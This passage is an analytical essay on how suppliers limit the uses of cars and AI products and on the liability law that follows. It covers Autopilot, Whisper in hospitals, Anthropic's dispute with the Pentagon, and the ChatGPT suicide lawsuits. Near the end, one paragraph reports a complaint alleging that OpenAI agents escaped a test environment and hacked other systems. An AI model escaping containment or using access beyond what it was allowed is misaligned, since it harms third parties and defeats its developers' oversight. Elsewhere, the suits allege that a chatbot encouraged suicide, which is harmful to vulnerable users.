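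In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car went under a lorry that was crossing the highway. The highway had junctions, and Tesla had not designed the system for such roads. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The car would then enforce its operational design domain, instead of relying on the driver to follow the manual. The NTSB also asked for better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention, but it has no power to make manufacturers comply with its recommendations.

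In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told NTSB investigators that operational design domain limits did not apply to a driver assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

This position has some merit if the driver really is supervising. A driver can see roadworks, ice or a confusing junction that no map includes, and a quiet main road may be safer than a motorway in heavy rain. Under real supervision, the system's errors on an unsuitable road are no worse than those of ordinary cruise control. But a system that steers well for hours gives the driver less and less reason to watch, and the driver who has stopped watching is the same person who is supposed to notice that the road has changed. With lawn darts, a parent at least had a clear rule to enforce, whereas Autopilot's driver had to supervise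 the system, his own attention and the suitability of the road at the same time.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It raised its concerns about the driver controls with Tesla in a series of meetings from 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with the steering function. Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis, but conceded in its defect report, as quoted by NHTSA, that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

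In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised a free over-the-air software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In effect, Tesla moved from instructing drivers towards monitoring them and penalising inattention, but it did not block Autosteer outside motorways.

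NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have played a part. It concluded that, in certain circumstances, both the controls and the warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and said this matched Tesla's own conclusion. NHTSA also described the result as "foreseeable driver disengagement while driving and avoidable crashes". Because the disengagement was foreseeable, the manufacturer was responsible for planning for it. A driver who looks at his phone is misusing the car, but a supplier who knows that many drivers will do so has to design for them.

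On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. Some cars had crashed after receiving it, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Drivers also had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which makes that part more like an instruction. By May 2024 the agency had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. It is hard to judge the update's effect from that number alone, because 2 million cars would have some crashes whatever Tesla did. Judging it requires comparing the crash rate per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update.

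By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Being able to change products people already own is one of the advantages of software. The lawn dart ban did far worse with the sets in people's garages. But the figure measures how many cars have the new controls, and a driver in one of them can still use the steering function on a road with cross traffic.

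### A system locked to mapped roads

General Motors took the other approach with Super Cruise, which it introduced in 2017. The car compares its position with a detailed map and lets the driver take his hands off the wheel only on roads that the company has surveyed and approved. At first these were about 130,000 miles of motorway in the United States and Canada. A camera watches the driver's face, and if he looks away for too long, the system warns him and eventually slows the car.

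A driver cannot use Super Cruise on an unmapped road, whether out of habit or because he has not read the manual. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened on roads with cross traffic, and a lock restricting driver assistance to motorways would have prevented crashes of this kind. General Motors has since extended the map to other kinds of road. With each extension, the company must judge again whether the roads are safe, because the lock's protection depends on that judgement.

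The lock also doesn't prevent failures on approved roads. Ford's BlueCruise works on mapped motorways too. In early 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. People died in both crashes, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In the formula, k was close to 1 for unsuitable roads, but darkness and stopped cars occur on suitable ones, so a limit on road type could not prevent these crashes. Ford could narrow the domain further, for instance to daylight, but many drivers want help most on a long drive home at night.

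Cars are still an easy case for limits on use because the forbidden condition is physical, a sensor or a map can detect it, and the manufacturer knows what the system is for.

### Products without a single purpose

A general-purpose language model has no single intended purpose, so suppliers write usage policies that allow most uses and list exceptions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy as one of three layers of protection. The company trains Claude to behave well, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and has users agree not to use the model for purposes for which it "has not been developed or is not ready".

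In medicine, law and finance, these policies mostly set conditions on how the model is used instead of banning the subject. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and employment without human review. Under Anthropic's policy, businesses that use Claude to serve the public in law, healthcare, insurance or finance must have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches the customer, and must disclose that they used AI.

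A bank may use a model to draft an assessment of a loan application, but should not let it turn the applicant down by itself. This limit is sensible for a product that is useful but occasionally very wrong, because it keeps most of the benefit and leaves a person to make the decision where an error would do harm. However, the evidence on approval prompts suggests that this person may miss errors after seeing a few hundred correct drafts.

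The boundaries are not always clear to the public. When OpenAI issued its 2025 policies, some people thought ChatGPT would stop discussing health and law, and the company had to explain that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. A person who asks about his own symptoms still gets an answer. If he then changes his medication because of that answer, it is hard to say at what point a professional was supposed to be involved.

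### How suppliers find breaches

Suppliers look for breaches mainly with classifiers that scan requests and answers. Staff may review flagged accounts, and the supplier can then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Suppliers also act on reports from outsiders. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, then a presidential candidate, because OpenAI's rules forbade impersonation without consent and political campaigning. The bot was easy to find because its backers had launched it publicly.

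A classifier is suited to enforcing limits on subject matter, because the request itself reveals the breach, as when someone asks for help making a nerve agent. It can't tell whether a professional has reviewed the output, because that review happens outside the model. Two clinics might send identical requests for a treatment plan, and the supplier's logs would look the same even if a doctor checked every line at one clinic and the other forwarded the text straight to the patient.

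A supplier could learn more by requiring a business to describe its review process, submit to audits, or report how often its professionals changed the model's drafts. It could then follow up with, for example, a clinic whose doctors had changed none of 10,000 drafts. These checks cost money and annoy customers. They also work only for businesses, not for an individual who uses an ordinary account for his own legal dispute.

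Monitoring also requires access to the traffic. A supplier that keeps none of a customer's data may miss a pattern of breaches, and one that publishes the model for anyone to download has no traffic to monitor.

### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022 and let anyone download and build on it. In the documentation, OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk domains or for decisions where errors in the text could have serious consequences. This limit depended entirely on users following it, since OpenAI had no accounts to close and could not see what people did with their copies.

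Hospitals were soon using products based on Whisper. In October 2024 Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had adopted a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla that records and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

Whisper sometimes invents text. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested it on thousands of short recordings, many from people with aphasia, a speech disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of those inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim of authority, which makes roughly one harmful invention in 260 recordings. The rate in hospitals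 could have been higher or lower, because consultations differ from the test recordings and Nabla had modified the model. The study did not measure whether such errors injured patients.

As a safeguard, Nabla required doctors to read and approve each note. But its tool deleted the original audio for data safety, so doctors who doubted a sentence could check it only against their memory of the visit. They would probably notice an invented drug in a note about a patient they saw ten minutes earlier, but they might miss an invented detail about how long the pain had lasted.

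Whisper is now old, and these figures should not be applied to current transcription systems, but the way the limit failed is still relevant. OpenAI's advice passed from its documentation to a company that built a product, then to the hospital managers who bought it, then to doctors who may never have heard of Whisper. Each of them could believe that somebody else had dealt with the risk. The limit on lawn darts failed with only two people in the chain, the parent and the child.

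Nabla may also have been right to go ahead. Doctors spend a lot of time on notes, and tired doctors make mistakes in them too. A contract, unlike a blanket instruction against use in high-risk domains, could have given Nabla a way to show OpenAI that its particular use was safe enough, and let OpenAI require Nabla to keep the audio.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The most serious recent dispute over a use limit concerned Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security work. The terms were looser than those for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

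The two prohibitions were among the weaker kinds of limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not access the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. If the Department had broken the terms in secret, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

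Such light restrictions had a practical reason. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards blocked some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. A military user whose requests were blocked during an operation would have less time to wait for a fix.

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

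### Whether the models are reliable enough

Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons concerned product safety. He did not object to them in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes him as writing that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also wrote that they could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He had earlier told the Department by email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

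A weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person is close to a textbook case for limiting a product's use, because nobody is there to catch a rare error and the error cannot be undone. Testing would also be difficult. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 realistic trials without a mistake to show that a model picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions, and a real enemy would try to make the battlefield unlike the trials.

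Anthropic's argument for the surveillance limit was only partly about reliability. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main concern was that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a picture of a person's whole life, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. A perfectly reliable model would make that problem worse. People can therefore accept the argument about weapons without accepting the one about surveillance, or the reverse.

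### The government's case

The government mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

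Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, raises the same concern more mildly. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the supplier of a critical system creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair objection to any limit that requires permission at short notice, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers to respond. It applies less well to a fixed prohibition that both sides know about beforehand, because the commander can plan to use something else.

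Both sides in a sense argued from the same fact, that nobody can fully predict what such a model will do. Anthropic argued that a person should therefore stay in control of the weapon, while the government argued that a supplier with strong views might train the next version to refuse. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could be reason enough to exclude it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

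### The rulings so far

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and formally did so in early March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August the district court in California set aside the first designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law concerned adversaries who might sabotage a system. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Department had considered, and stressed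 that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law behind it has a broader definition of risk, and the majority held that it covers a supplier who shapes a product to deny some of its functions, even with good motives. Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not reassure the majority, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic trains each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor who openly enforces the terms of use. She warned that the next supplier would have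 to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's concern about shutdowns fits a technical lock better than it fits these two contract terms. A lock can misfire, as the CDC found with the commercial model's safeguards, but a contract clause cannot stop a program mid-operation. The terms could lead to a lock if Anthropic later trained its limits into the model, and the judges disagreed about whether that possibility was the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

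On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The second designation stands until the full court takes up the case. Morse (2026) expects it to do so because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

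Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the military was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If the replacements come without the two limits and are no more reliable than Claude, Anthropic's refusal will have kept its own product out of autonomous weapons without making those weapons any safer. A supplier can limit how its own product is used, but a limit on a whole class of uses has to come from the customer or from somebody with authority over all the suppliers.

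## What the law allows a warning or a use limit to excuse

If a warning or use limit fails to prevent an injury and the injured person sues, the supplier may argue that it owes nothing because the user ignored the warning or broke the terms of use. American courts have accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others. European legislators have mostly rejected it.

### Two American positions on warnings

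American courts developed most of product liability law case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in works called Restatements, which courts can adopt or ignore. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) made sellers liable for injuries from unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken care. But under comment j, a note to this rule, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe for those who do is not defective.

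The Washington Supreme Court reached this kind of result in 1986. Honda had designed a small motorcycle for trails and warned riders to keep it off the road. Two boys rode one on the road anyway, which their parents had also forbidden. They ignored stop signs and, because they were looking elsewhere, did not see the truck they hit. The court held that Honda was not responsible. Comment j can evidently excuse a maker even when it cannot reasonably expect every user to obey the warning, as with a motorcycle small enough for children.

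The rule still has some merit, because the user can often avoid the harm more easily than anyone else, and damages for people who ignore clear instructions raise the price for people who follow them. But it assumes that people heed warnings, which the evidence on labels and chatbot notices does not support. Hoffman (2017) describes how courts also used this assumption, which comes from comment j, against sellers. If a seller gave no adequate warning, courts presumed that the plaintiff would have heeded one, and the seller had to prove otherwise.

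The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, takes the opposite position in comment l to its section 2. If the seller can reasonably design a risk out of the product, it must do so, and a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk is not enough. Users may not see the warning, may be inattentive, or may lack the motivation to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a worker loses his balance on the step of a moving refuse lorry and catches his foot in the compactor. The lorry had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but it could not prevent an accidental slip.

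### The exploding tyre

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court expressly refused to follow comment j and upheld, by five votes to four, an award of damages to a man who had acted against a product's warning. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch Goodrich tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim, and leaning over the tyre as he inflated it, when it exploded. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned never to do either.

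Martinez's lawyers argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre on its rim. They did not criticise the warning. Goodrich's own expert testified that on the wrong rim its bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the stronger type would hold to at least 130. A competitor had described the weakness in a patent application in 1955. Others had adopted the stronger bead by 1982, and Goodrich began using it in some of its tyres in 1991, a year after it made the one that injured Martinez.

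The warning had failed for ordinary reasons. Martinez had just removed a 16-inch tyre from the same rim, so he thought the rim was 16 inches too. A colleague testified that the machine for holding tyres in place was broken, and there was no evidence that the workshop had the other safety equipment the label called for.

The dissenting judges pointed out that few reported accidents had involved tyres with this label. Goodrich said that 33 of the 34 other lawsuits it had faced over mismatched tyres concerned tyres without the picture. The new label may have worked very well, or few tyres with it may have been in use yet. It is impossible to tell which without knowing how many tyres of each kind were in use. The majority thought the point was relevant but left it to the jury to weigh.

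### The test of a reasonable alternative design

Under the Third Restatement, a plaintiff who claims that a design was defective must identify a feasible alternative that would have prevented or reduced the injury. The alternative's advantages must outweigh its disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness. The jury may consider warnings and what the supplier's marketing led people to expect. A design that prevents the plaintiff's injury but creates equal or greater dangers elsewhere does not qualify as an alternative. Goodrich argued that a tyre with the stronger bead would burst on the road instead, but its witnesses could not name anyone who had been hurt that way.

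A chatbot supplier could make a similar argument. If a family says that the chatbot should have ended every conversation in which somebody mentioned suicide, the supplier might answer that this would abandon people who had nobody else to talk to at that hour. The family could then propose a narrower restriction, such as refusing to discuss methods while still offering help, and the supplier would need a different objection.

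Texas applies a related rule to use limits. In 1999 the same court considered a case in which a child had injured another child with a disposable lighter that the manufacturer intended only for adults. According to LexPlug's *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp.*, the lighter could still be defective, provided that a safer design was available and the lighter's dangers outweighed its usefulness to adults. An age limit in a chatbot's terms would therefore not by itself rule out a finding of defect in Texas, but a court would weigh adults' interest in an unrestricted version.

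It can help the supplier if accidents from the misuse are rare. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, Chief Justice Hecht considered a lift that tipped over when workers moved it with a man at the top, despite warnings on the machine. The company had sold more than 100,000 such lifts, and the court knew of no other accident from misuse so extreme. As Phillips and Shoebotham (2015) explain in *Texas Supreme Court*, juries ordinarily weigh a product's risk against its usefulness, but here the judges decided the question themselves and overturned the jury's award of damages. A chatbot supplier would find this defence harder to use, because its exposure is much greater.

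Requiring an alternative design also favours suppliers of products that nobody understands well. Martinez could point to a particular piece of wire, but if a model gives a fatal answer for no known reason, the victim's family may be unable to say which change would have prevented it. In Texas, plaintiffs cannot prove a design defect without showing that a safer alternative existed. California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, is easier on plaintiffs. Since 1978, they have been able to win there by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, once they show that the design caused the injury, the supplier must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

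The Second Restatement has a separate comment for products that no one can make completely safe, such as the rabies vaccine. It treats such a product as acceptable if the maker prepares it properly and warns of its dangers. Suppliers might prefer to compare their language models to medicines, since a model also has great benefits and no known version free of failures. But a regulator approves a vaccine before sale, and a doctor usually decides who gets it. The law can let drug makers rely more on warnings partly because these controls exist.

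### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to follow the engineering order of controls for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 9(5), the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add control measures where appropriate. It must also give the organisations that use the system information and, if they need it, training. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, must be acceptable.

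The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The phrase "technically feasible" also sounds stricter than the American test, which lets a supplier reject a safer design because it costs too much. How strict it is in practice will depend on who decides what is feasible and acceptable, and the provider will often make the first assessment itself.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

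The Act also gives limits on use a legal effect that has little to do with safety. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions and marketing. If the provider of a general model rules out recruitment and an employer adapts the model to rank applicants anyway, the employer can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The employer may be better placed to check the rankings, but it can't retrain the model, so duties about design could fall on a company that can't change the design.

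### The new Product Liability Directive

Compensation is covered by a separate directive, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on a server. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

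A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its labelling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of a directive), a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a supplier cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse resulting from a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Honda might well have lost the trail bike case under this approach.

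Suppliers cannot contract out of liability under the directive, so a clause under which users rely on answers at their own risk has no effect on a claim. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and ignoring a clear warning could count as fault.

The recitals also exclude information, such as the text of an e-book. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A supplier could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information too. A claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, whereas the chatbot's software generated the advice. The claimant's argument seems better, but the court has not yet decided the question.

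### Notices in court: Walters and Moffatt

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), warnings about errors helped the supplier defeat a defamation claim. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document and OpenAI warned users about errors. It also held that Walters had failed to show carelessness or any actual loss.

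The case gives little support to the idea that a notice excuses physical injuries. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so a notice can keep the statement from being defamatory. The journalist also had the real documents, found the error and did not publish it. A patient who believes a wrong answer about her medicine is harmed whether or not a reasonable reader would have believed it.

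In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because its website's chatbot had misinformed him. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Its answer linked to a page showing that the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

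Neither decision binds other courts, and both cases have ended. The decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the facts differ. The journalist was using a general tool on a subject where he could check the answer, and he did check it, while Moffatt was asking a company about its own prices. A supplier that invites people to rely on a chatbot for a particular purpose will find it hard to argue later that they should not have relied on it.

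### The app as a product: Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the mother's claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it.

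The notice that everything the characters said was made up did not stop the case at that point. The parties settled, so no jury considered the notice, and the judge's ruling is therefore only an influential early step. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

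### Terms of use as a defence: Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents say the chatbot encouraged him and gave him information about methods. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue under the consumer test that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

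OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It blamed what it called Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product (quoted in TechSpot). It also pointed to suicidal thoughts he had before he used the chatbot, according to PC Gamer. OpenAI's terms require users to follow its policies, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer found it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking those terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

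The contract defence has obvious gaps. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and the parents are suing partly for their own loss. Under the Third Restatement, a seller's disclaimers also do not bar claims for injuries from new products. The terms are more useful to OpenAI as evidence of misuse. In California, however, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the supplier could not reasonably have foreseen it. Ordinary carelessness by the user merely reduces the damages.

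Suicidal conversations don't look extraordinary, since OpenAI's later estimate implies that more than a million people had them each week. In its defence, OpenAI said the records show that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). These referrals may help OpenAI to show that it took care, or that something else caused the death. But they also show that OpenAI expected such conversations, because it had prepared advice for them.

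The case is still at an early stage, and there appears to be no ruling yet on the terms-of-use defence. In February 2026 a judge joined it with 11 others, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Several of the families argue that the design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn them. They object to the chatbot's flattery, its human manner and its memory of intimate details. In July, lawyers expected the number of cases to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The court approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In December the families were still waiting to learn whether the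 law can hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

### Failures that nobody foresaw in detail

Even if breach of the terms fails as a defence, a supplier can argue that it could not have foreseen what its model would do. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how precisely the law requires the supplier to foresee the harm.

| What the supplier knew before release | Example | Likely position |
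|---|---|---|
| The particular failure | Testers had seen the chatbot tell people to stop their epilepsy drugs | Foreseeable |
| The kind of harm, but not how it would happen | The chatbot sometimes gave dangerous medical advice, but nobody had tested it on epilepsy | Usually foreseeable |
| Only that some failures would be surprising | An agent causes a kind of damage that nobody had considered | Unsettled in the United States, and the supplier may be liable in the EU |

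Courts have long held people liable for foreseeable kinds of harm that come about in unforeseeable ways. In a Scottish case from 1963, postal workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The paraffin vapour exploded, which nobody had expected, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. A chatbot supplier that knows its product gives dangerous medical advice is in much the same position, even if it cannot predict the drug or the wording.

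The harder case, in the last row of the table, is Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a system it knew would make things up. The Georgia court rejected this because it would make OpenAI at fault for operating ChatGPT at all, however careful it was. The reasoning is persuasive, at least on negligence. Car makers also know that some of their cars will crash, and we don't consider selling cars negligent for that reason alone.

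Knowing that failures will occur still matters, because it can make general precautions worth their cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose that releasing new versions gradually would prevent a tenth of the 364 severe failures a year that the imaginary chatbot has after all three controls. If each failure does $10 million of harm, gradual release would prevent about $360 million of harm a year. A supplier that refused to spend $100 million on it would fail Hand's test, even though it could not have predicted which conversations would go wrong.

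A plaintiff who cannot show that the supplier foresaw a failure might instead show that the supplier neglected precautions against unknown failures, such as releasing the product gradually, monitoring it and quickly withdrawing a faulty version. This seems a better test than whether the supplier could have predicted the exact event, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate how many unknown failures a precaution would prevent.

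Where liability does not require carelessness, the outcome depends largely on which familiar kind of defect a bad answer resembles. If a bottle of lemonade leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, American law holds the manufacturer liable however careful it was, because the bottle departed from its intended design. A plaintiff could argue that a fatal answer also departs from the supplier's intended design. The supplier would reply that every user gets the same model and that nothing went wrong in making it, so the plaintiff must prove that the design was defective. The supplier's argument fits the existing categories better, though the plaintiff's is closer to the experience of a user who gets one bad answer from a product that works for almost everybody else.

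European law is more favourable to the plaintiff. According to the recitals to the new directive, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Countries may allow a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but general awareness of a danger probably defeats it. In 1995, under the old directive, Germany's highest civil court refused this defence to the seller of a mineral water bottle that exploded. No available inspection could reliably find every fine crack, but it was generally known that bottles could have them. The same reasoning could apply to chatbots, which are widely known to invent things. The new directive also sometimes lets a court presume a defect when it cannot easily establish how a complex product failed.

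American suppliers still defend themselves by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument is stronger if the gunman's messages looked innocent than if they described an attack. In California, since January 2026, the developer of an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

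For AI agents, the defence may weaken with each reported incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against five AI developers, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. It also alleges other intrusions, including one into an Australian government health database. These are allegations, but a developer that has investigated such events can't easily claim in court later that it didn't foresee an agent leaving its test environment.

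### Protection for the supplier and protection for the user

A control can protect a supplier in court without protecting users. If OpenAI won the Raine case because of its terms of use, the terms would have saved it money without making any conversation safer. Conversely, a hotline number may save lives but make a lawsuit harder to defend, because it is evidence that the supplier expected suicidal users.

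Liability can still reduce harm by making dangerous designs expensive, but only to the extent that suppliers expect to pay. If three-quarters of the injured people in the example either never sue or lose because of a disclaimer, gradual release saves the supplier about $90 million in damages instead of $360 million. A supplier who considers only money will not choose gradual release, because it costs $100 million. Every legal excuse that does not reflect a reduction in harm weakens the supplier's incentive to prevent harm.

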